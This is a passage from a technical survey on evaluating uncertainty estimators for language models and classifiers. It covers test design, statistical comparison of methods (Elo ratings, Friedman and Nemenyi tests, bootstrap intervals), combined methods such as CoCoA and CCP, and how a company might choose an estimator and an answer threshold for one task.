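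Instructions that encourage the model to sound certain did more harm, lowering PRR on several datasets, especially for probability-based methods with GPT-4o-mini. Methods based on agreement among samples were less affected. Varshney and colleagues instead use adversarial inputs, which aim to make the model answer wrongly. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a full test needs both. It should also report accuracy with and without the added instruction, since the instruction may change the answers as well as the uncertainty scores.

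For long answers, Bakman and colleagues split the text into claims and compared ways of scoring each one. The best approach was to write a question for the claim, have the model answer it, and score the new answer. If the new answer disagreed with the claim, they gave the claim the highest uncertainty. Using several questions per claim helped further, but PRR remained lower than on short questions.

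### Cost, choice of tasks and relevance

Such a test takes a lot of compute, especially for methods that need ten samples per question. Testers can reduce the compute by storing the outputs and samples once and computing many estimators from them, and by using fewer questions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used AbstentionBench's fast mode, which takes 100 prompts from each of 18 datasets, to evaluate models of four sizes at ten checkpoints. Using fewer questions makes the results less precise, though. If a model abstains on about half of 100 unanswerable questions, the 95% interval is roughly ten percentage points either way, so a small test can find large failures but cannot rank methods that perform similarly.

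The choice of tasks is partly arbitrary, and it can decide which method scores best. Kirichenko and colleagues started from 82 candidate datasets and kept those where abstaining is the right response to at least some questions. They acknowledge that their six groups overlap and do not cover everything. Publishing the selection rule makes it harder to choose datasets that favor a particular method, but it does not make the selection representative. It would be better to choose tasks by the known causes of failure, such as several valid answers, shared mistakes or unknown classes, and to publish the result for each task so that readers can ignore the tasks that don't matter to them.

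A company with only one task has little reason to test on others when choosing an estimator. Agnimo and colleagues found that the ranking of estimators on one dataset barely predicted their ranking on another, so the company should test on labeled examples of its own task. But the inputs for a single task can also change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or users begin to ask questions that the product's documents don't answer. The company therefore still needs the tests with shifted inputs, unanswerable questions and transferred thresholds, built from its own data where possible. Researchers who present a method as generally useful also need to test it on other tasks.

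### Should confidences be coherent as probabilities?

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, proposed a different kind of test in July 2026. They argue that good calibration is not enough, and they add tests of whether the confidences could all come from one consistent set of beliefs:

- Confidences in answers that exclude one another should sum to 1.
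- Confidence in a two-step answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the first. If these are 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer should get 0.72.
- Confidence in a two-step answer should not exceed confidence in its second step once the model knows the first. A model should be no surer of where a film's director was born than it would be if someone told it the director's name.
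- Rephrasing a question or answer should not change the confidence.

They tested three estimators on a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters: stated confidence, a version of P(True), and agreement, which is the share of 16 samples that give the same answer. The sum of the stated confidences for different answers to a question differed from 1 by about 5 on average, so the model was almost certain of several incompatible answers. Agreement scores sum to 1 by construction. Agreement also best separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for the others. But on 31% of the two-step questions, it was higher for the whole question than for the easier second step alone.

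Some of these violations could be due to chance. With 16 samples, an agreement score near 70% has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An estimator that gives nearly everything a confidence of 1 can also look coherent, since 1 times 1 is 1. Matta and colleagues warn against reading such results as a success.

Most of these rules are optional for selective prediction. For example, squaring every confidence would break the sum rule but leave the ranking unchanged. The rule about the second step matters because an estimator that breaks it could reverse the order of two questions, making a system answer the harder one and decline the easier one. Rephrasing also matters because a small change in wording could move an answer across the threshold. A test of abstention should include these two checks. The sum and product rules matter when a system uses confidences as probabilities,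 for example to estimate the chance that every step in a chain is right.

### A sample test plan

The plan below is for a researcher who claims that a new estimator works in general. Every part should include MaxProb or sequence probability as a baseline, use several training runs or sets of samples, and report accuracy alongside the ranking metric.

| Part of the test | Images or tables | Generated text | What to measure |
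|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain inputs | Held-out data from several fields | Short answers, mathematics, summaries | AURC or AUGRC, with errors as labels |
| Shifted inputs with known labels | Another hospital, image damage, records from a later year | Questions from another source, typos, chat history | The same, and the change from in-domain |
| Inputs with no right answer | Similar and very different new classes | False premises, missing context, unknown answers | Separation from right answers to normal inputs |
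| Adversarial inputs | Images built to mislead the classifier | Questions built to mislead the model, and instructions to sound certain | The same as in-domain, with accuracy before and after |
| Exact checks | Not needed, but inspect confident errors for wrong labels | Code with unit tests, constrained writing | AURC or AUGRC, and the share of readable outputs |
| Long outputs | Not applicable | Answers split into claims | Ranking of claims within and across answers |
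| Transferred threshold | Set in-domain, use on shifted data | Set on one task, use on another | Coverage, selective risk and share of errors caught |
| Known damage | Increasing noise or blur | Increasing share of shuffled words | Whether uncertainty rises, reported separately |
| Consistency | Small changes that keep the label | Rephrased questions, two-step questions | How often the decision to answer changes or contradicts an easier question |

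## How should results be combined and a method chosen?

Results from other tasks can narrow the choice to a few confidence estimators, but the final choice should be based on labeled examples from the user's own task. An overall score across tasks is a poor substitute, because which method ranks first can depend on how the results are combined.

### How the summary can decide the winner

Suppose two methods have these AUROCs on four tasks:

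| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Method A scores slightly better on three tasks and much worse on the fourth. Which method looks better depends on which of four common summaries is used. Regret, in the last row, is the gap between a method's score on a task and the best score any method achieved on that task.

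| Summary | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.25 | 1.75 | A |
| Mean AUROC | 0.730 | 0.765 | B |
| Lowest AUROC | 0.55 | 0.75 | B |
| Largest regret | 0.20 | 0.02 | B |

The right summary depends on how someone will use the method. The mean suits a company that will use one method equally often on all four tasks. If task 4 makes up a share $w$ of the company's questions and the other tasks split the rest evenly, A's average is $0.79(1-w)+0.55w$ and B's is $0.77(1-w)+0.75w$. A is better only if $w$ is below 1/11, or about 9%. The lowest score and the largest regret suit someone who must choose a method before knowing the task. The average rank reflects how often a method beats the others, which users rarely need to know.

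The average rank ignores the size of the gaps between scores and depends on which other methods are included. Suppose researchers add three poor methods that score 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 on every task. A now ranks fifth on task 4, so its average rank worsens to 2.0, while B's stays at 1.75. B now has the better average rank, although neither method has changed. This can happen in real comparisons, since many of the 46 estimators that Agnimo and colleagues tested are variants of one another.

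An average rank can also make a method that does very well in only some settings look mediocre. Agnimo and colleagues ranked output length alongside their estimators by AUROC. Its average rank was 21.2, similar to the 24.4 of mean token entropy, which averages the uncertainty of the model's token predictions. But output length was among the top three in three of the 12 combinations of dataset and model, and mean token entropy never was. The ranks of output length also varied more, with a standard deviation of 17.3 compared with 9.9 for mean token entropy.

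Averaging scores across tasks works poorly when the scores have very different sizes. With the vision transformer in the FD-Shifts tests, MaxProb's AURC (multiplied by 1,000) was 0.09 on in-domain tissue images and 404 on CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers. Ranking the tissue images perfectly would barely change a method's average. Pugnana and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each error rate by that of a trivial classifier.

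A method's lowest score depends on a single task, which may be one where every method fails. Regret corrects for this by measuring how far a method falls short of the best score on the same task. But that best score is partly luck, and it tends to rise as researchers add more methods, which inflates every method's regret. Averaging regret across tasks, instead of taking the largest value, always ranks the methods in the same order as their mean scores, so it adds nothing to the comparison.

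### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose to summarize experiments with Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo designed for chess players. Every method starts with 1,000 points. At each step, a program picks a combination of dataset and language model, then picks two methods, and the one with the higher AUROC on that combination wins the "game". If the methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

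$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

and A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Ielanskyi and colleagues set $K$ to 2, so a win between two equally rated methods moves one point from the loser to the winner. They run 100,000 steps and average the ratings over the last 1,000.

A method that beats another three times out of four finishes $400\log_{10}3$, or about 191, Elo points ahead. If only A and B from the example were compared, A would have about 1,095 points and B 905, despite A's failure on task 4. Like the average rank, Elo counts wins but not their margins. If every method runs on every combination equally often, the two summaries give essentially the same order.

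Elo has an advantage when researchers have tested methods on only partly overlapping sets of tasks, because it can compare two methods through a third. This comparison assumes that one number can describe a method's strength on every task. Suppose C beats A three times out of four on question answering, and A beats D three times out of four on code. The ratings would put C about 382 points above D, which implies that C would beat D nine times out of ten. But nobody has tested C on code, and it might be useless there.

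The mix of experiments also affects the ratings. Ielanskyi and colleagues list nine combinations with correctness labels that use the constrained-writing dataset COLLIE and only two that use TriviaQA. If the program draws each combination equally often, COLLIE counts more than four times as much as TriviaQA in the overall rating.

The researchers also calculated separate ratings for question answering, constrained writing, code, unanswerable questions and damaged inputs, and for models with and without instruction training. They present the ratings as a chart. Apart from the good results of sequence probability and EigenScore on code, they describe these main differences in the text:

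- Perplexity had an above-average rating on instruction-trained models, but it was not the obvious choice for any single task.
- Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning, as TokenSAR does, made results worse in most settings.
- P(True) did not stand out on any task.
- Simple methods were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering.

Perplexity's rating illustrates why the separate ratings are more useful than the overall one, since a user with one task gains little from a method that is fairly good at everything.

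Elo ratings always average 1,000, so a high rating shows that a method beats the others, but not that it works well. Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore included a random score as a competitor. On models without instruction training, the random score had a high rating, which means the real methods often failed to beat it.

### How many datasets a significance test needs

If two methods were equally good and ties never happened, one of them would win at least three of four tasks 62.5% of the time. A's three wins are therefore no evidence that it usually does better than B.

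The Friedman test, which Pugnana and colleagues used for their 18 methods, extends this reasoning to more than two methods. Researchers rank $k$ methods on each of $N$ datasets and calculate each method's average rank $R_j$. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

If the methods are equally good, their average ranks should be close to $(k+1)/2$, and the statistic should be small. Suppose five methods have average ranks of 1.5, 2.25, 3, 3.5 and 4.75 on four datasets. The statistic is 9.8, just above the usual limit of 9.49 for five methods at the 0.05 level (the limit is only approximate with so few datasets). Researchers can then conclude that at least some of the methods differ.

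The Nemenyi test identifies which ones. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least

$$\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

apart, where $q$ is 2.728 for five methods at the 0.05 level. With four datasets, the required gap is 3.05, and the largest possible gap is only 4. In the example, the best and worst methods are 3.25 apart and differ significantly, but no other pair does. With 17 datasets, the number in the comparison by Varshney and colleagues, the required gap would be 1.48.

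The formula assumes that the datasets are independent, which they rarely are. SNLI and MNLI both test inference, so a method that does well on one will often do well on the other for the same reason. Related datasets therefore count as a smaller number of independent ones, as correlated estimates from different language models do. By the formula used for those estimates, seventeen datasets split evenly between three tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 within each task, would count as about five independent datasets. The required gap would then rise from 1.5 to about 2.7.

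The same problem arises when researchers test several models on one dataset and count each combination separately. It is safer to average the results within each task, then compare the methods across tasks. But with five methods and only three tasks, two methods' average ranks would have to be at least 3.5 apart to differ significantly, so hardly any comparison could reach significance. A claim that a method works across tasks needs testing on many different tasks, and adding datasets for the same task helps much less.

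Even with enough datasets, these tests can miss the differences that matter most to a user. If one method clearly wins on ten summarization datasets and another clearly wins on ten mathematics datasets, both have an average rank of 1.5, and neither test detects a difference. Yet using the wrong method for either task gives much worse results. Researchers who expect such reversals should compare the methods separately for each type of task.

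### CoCoA: probability combined with agreement

Some methods come close to working everywhere, and the most promising ones combine two signals. Vashurin and several colleagues developed CoCoA, short for "confidence-consistency aggregation". It multiplies the improbability of an answer $y^*$ by how much it differs from other sampled answers:

$$U(y^*\mid x)=-\ln P(y^*\mid x)\times\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y^*,y^{(i)})\bigr).$$

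Here, $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(M)}$ are the samples, and $s$ is their similarity in meaning to the main answer, from 0 to 1.

The product can correct sequence probability's penalty for length. In the table, a correct 40-token answer is ranked against a one-word guess.

| Answer | $-\ln P$ | Average difference from samples | CoCoA uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens at 95% each, and the samples nearly all agree | 2.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
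| One token at 40%, and most samples differ | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Sequence probability alone would withhold the long answer first, while CoCoA would withhold the guess first.

Because CoCoA multiplies its factors, the uncertainty is zero whenever the second factor is zero, however improbable the answer is. This happens when every sample repeats the same wrong answer, so CoCoA can't detect the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. Questions with several valid answers also remain a problem.

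Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared CoCoA with three other kinds of method on Llama 3.2 3B, using BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), TriviaQA, GSM8K and the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They suggest that high-risk applications could use the larger of CoCoA's two signals instead of their product, which would withhold more answers but let fewer doubtful ones through. The table gives AUROCs. Agreement and repeated stated confidence use five separate samples, and CoCoA uses ten.

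| Method | BoolQ | SQuAD | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | 0.687 | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.786 |
| Sequence probability | 0.673 | 0.836 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Agreement among samples | n/a | 0.758 | 0.793 | n/a |
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.646 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.548 |
| Stated confidence, asked five times | 0.636 | 0.746 | 0.690 | 0.736 |

Hobelsberger and colleagues conclude that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall and improves both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers. Their AUROCs do not support the claim about separation. CoCoA beats sequence probability by 0.014 on BoolQ and 0.008 on SQuAD, ties on TriviaQA and loses by 0.052 on GSM8K. As with A and B, the method with the better average rank, here CoCoA, has the lower mean AUROC (0.790 against 0.797). CoCoA's two leads are also smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is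 roughly 0.02 to 0.03 with this many questions.

The loss on GSM8K fits LM-Polygraph's results, where the agreement method DegMat was also weak on that dataset. CoCoA had the lowest calibration error of all the methods on SQuAD and GSM8K, but not on the other two datasets. The researchers used the lowest score and the 98th percentile in the test data to convert scores into confidences between 0 and 1, and the calibration errors depend on this choice.

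CoCoA worked well enough for selective prediction. When the system answered only if its confidence was above 0.8, accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 61% to 87%, with 53% of the questions answered. On BoolQ, accuracy rose from 79% to 91%, but the system answered only 33% of the questions. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of sequence probability at the same coverage, so these gains don't show that the ten extra samples are worth the added computation.

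### CocoaMSP and CCP on more varied tasks

Agnimo and colleagues provide a harder test of combined methods, since their datasets also test faithfulness to a document and handling of false premises. Their CocoaMSP is the same product of probability and disagreement, but it uses a different model to measure similarity. They judged each estimator by its mean AUROC and by how much its rank varied, and found that CCP and CocoaMSP offered the best compromise between the two.

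The next table adds two measures of safety. The largest regret is an estimator's biggest shortfall from the best estimator on any of the four datasets, using averages over the three language models. The last column gives each estimator's lowest AUROC among the 12 combinations of dataset and model.

| Estimator | Mean AUROC | Largest regret | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.67 | 0.08 | about 0.49 |
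| Sequence probability | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| AttentionScore | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

CCP has the best mean and the smallest regret, but it was no better than guessing on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B. Sequence probability's lowest score is higher than those of the other three methods, but only by about 0.03, which is small compared with the sampling error. A cautious user could reasonably choose either, and sequence probability needs less compute.

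CocoaMSP beat sequence probability with all three models on PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki, and lost to it with all three on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. Each method won six comparisons, so a total count of wins would hide how much the result depends on the dataset. Agreement methods such as DegMat show the same split, so adding agreement to probability seems to help where agreement is a useful signal and hurt where it isn't.

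A bad signal hurts a method that combines several signals less than one that relies on it alone. On RAGTruth, for instance, CocoaMSP averaged 0.62, compared with 0.43 for the implication version of DegMat. But users of a combined method still need to know which signals work on a task.

Low variation in rank, the second criterion in this comparison, also needs care, because an estimator that always came last would have no variation. The criterion is useful only for choosing among estimators that already perform well on average.

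### Margins between the top classes

Liang and colleagues propose two margin-based confidence scores for classifiers. The basic idea comes from older work on support vector machines, which used the gap between the two highest raw outputs as the confidence. Liang and colleagues argue that using this gap avoids MaxProb's sensitivity to the scale of the raw outputs. That sensitivity is also why temperature scaling can change MaxProb's ranking.

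Suppose a classifier has five classes. Its raw outputs for one image are 4, 2 and three values too low to matter. Its raw outputs for another image are 4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5.

| | Margin | MaxProb | Margin, outputs tripled | MaxProb, outputs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong rival class | 2 | 88.1% | 6 | 99.75% |
| Four weaker rival classes | 2.5 | 75.3% | 7.5 | 99.78% |

The margin always ranks the second image as safer. MaxProb ranks the first image as safer with the original outputs, but the second after the outputs are tripled. Margins also avoid MaxProb's rounding problem.

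A stable order can still be wrong. If the original probabilities were accurate, the prediction for the first image would have an 88% chance of being right and the second only 75%, so the margin would rank them wrongly. Under Chow's rule, MaxProb is the better choice whenever the probabilities are correct. Margins can do better only when the probabilities are wrong in a way that affects the ranking, which is common under distribution shift but has to be tested. With two classes, the margin and MaxProb always give the same order.

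Liang and colleagues report that their scores were more reliable than existing ones on various classification tasks and networks, including under moderate shifts. The scores work with any trained classifier and don't need its training data, which helps in fields such as healthcare, where that data is often private. Their evidence is broader than CoCoA's in that it covers ordinary errors, unknown classes and shifted images together. But it covers only classifiers, and the researchers claim no advantage under severe shifts.

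### Choosing a method for one task

The user should first decide what the score is for and how much mistakes cost. Suppose a company's language model answers customers' questions from product manuals, and a wrong answer costs ten times as much as passing the question to staff. By Chow's rule, the system should answer only when the chance of an error is below 10%.

The company can then compare methods by their total cost. Suppose the model would get 40 of 200 test questions wrong if it answered them all. With one method, the system answers 160 questions and gets 12 wrong. With another, it answers 140 and gets 7 wrong. If a wrong answer costs 10 units and passing a question to staff costs 1, the total is 160 units for the first method (120 for errors and 40 for staff) and 130 for the second (70 and 60). Answering everything would cost 400 units, and answering nothing would cost 200. A company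 whose errors cost less might prefer the first method, because it answers more questions.

The comparison should include MaxProb or sequence probability as the cheap baseline. For generated text, output length is also worth including, because a complicated method that can't beat it is not worth its cost. The other candidates depend on how much access the user has to the model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest these starting points for small open models:

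| Access to the model | Candidates | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement methods that look for contradictions, such as Eccentricity | Weaker for faithfulness to a document and for false premises |
| Token probabilities | Sequence probability, and CCP for short answers and false premises | CCP needs a second model |
| Attention weights | AttentionScore for faithfulness to a document | Results on false premises vary by model, so compare it with output length |

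For the company's manuals, faithfulness to a document matters most, so sequence probability and AttentionScore would be sensible candidates. If its model service returned only text, the company would have to test agreement methods despite their poor record on this task, and might find that none is good enough.

Methods that use samples also require choosing settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary. Hobelsberger and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and found no single best value across tasks. For stated confidence, asking for five answers at once instead of in five separate runs changed the AUROC by about 0.03 on average, and sometimes improved it. Asking for all five at once is therefore worth trying first, since it needs only one run.

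### What 200 labeled cases can decide

The labeled cases should be a random sample of real inputs. If the company selects only difficult questions or ones customers complained about, the error rate and the ranking of methods may differ from those across all real inputs.

With 200 cases, small differences between methods are not reliable. If the model gets 160 right and 40 wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.88. Precision depends more on the number of errors than on the total number of cases, so a model that got only ten of the 200 wrong would give a much less precise result.

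A paired bootstrap gives a more precise comparison, because the same cases tend to be easy or hard for both methods. The user draws 200 cases from the sample with replacement, calculates both methods' scores on them, records the difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences. Agnimo and colleagues used this procedure to compare AUROCs. Questions about the same manual are not independent, so if the sample has several, it is better to draw whole manuals.

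If the sampling errors of the two AUROCs have a 0.8 correlation, the interval for their difference is about ±0.05. A lead of 0.03 would then be inconclusive, and the user would need about 550 labeled cases to establish it. But 200 cases would be enough to detect a gap as large as that between sequence probability and DegMat on RAGTruth with Mistral (0.76 against 0.29).

When the interval includes zero, the user should choose the cheaper method or label more cases. The same procedure works for costs. In the company's example, the two methods differ by only five errors, so the interval for the difference in cost might well include zero.

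Testing many methods on a small sample also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 46 methods were equally good, each with a standard error of 0.04. On average, the top-scoring method would score about 0.09 too high if the errors were independent, and about 0.04 too high if they had a correlation of 0.8. With five methods, it would score about 0.05 and 0.02 too high, respectively. This is a good reason to use published results to make a short list, and to check the chosen method on fresh cases.

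The company can also use the fresh cases to check the threshold. If the system answers 160 of 200 fresh questions and gets 12 wrong, its selective risk is 7.5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 13%. The company could not yet be confident of keeping the error rate below 10%. It could collect more labels, or start with a stricter threshold and relax it later.

### Checking again after a change

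A new model version, a different prompt, new manuals or a new group of customers can make the original comparison out of date. The company can monitor coverage without labels. If the share of questions passed to staff jumps from 20% to 35%, something about the inputs or the scores has changed. Stable coverage is less informative, because the model may have started making confident mistakes.

The company therefore also needs to label a new random sample from time to time, including questions whose answers the system withheld. If it labeled only the answered questions, it could estimate the selective risk but couldn't tell whether the system was withholding good answers.

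The new labels also help the company decide what to change. If the AUROC is about the same but the selective risk has risen, the company may only need a new threshold. If the AUROC has clearly fallen, the company should compare the candidates again, starting with the baseline that needs little compute.
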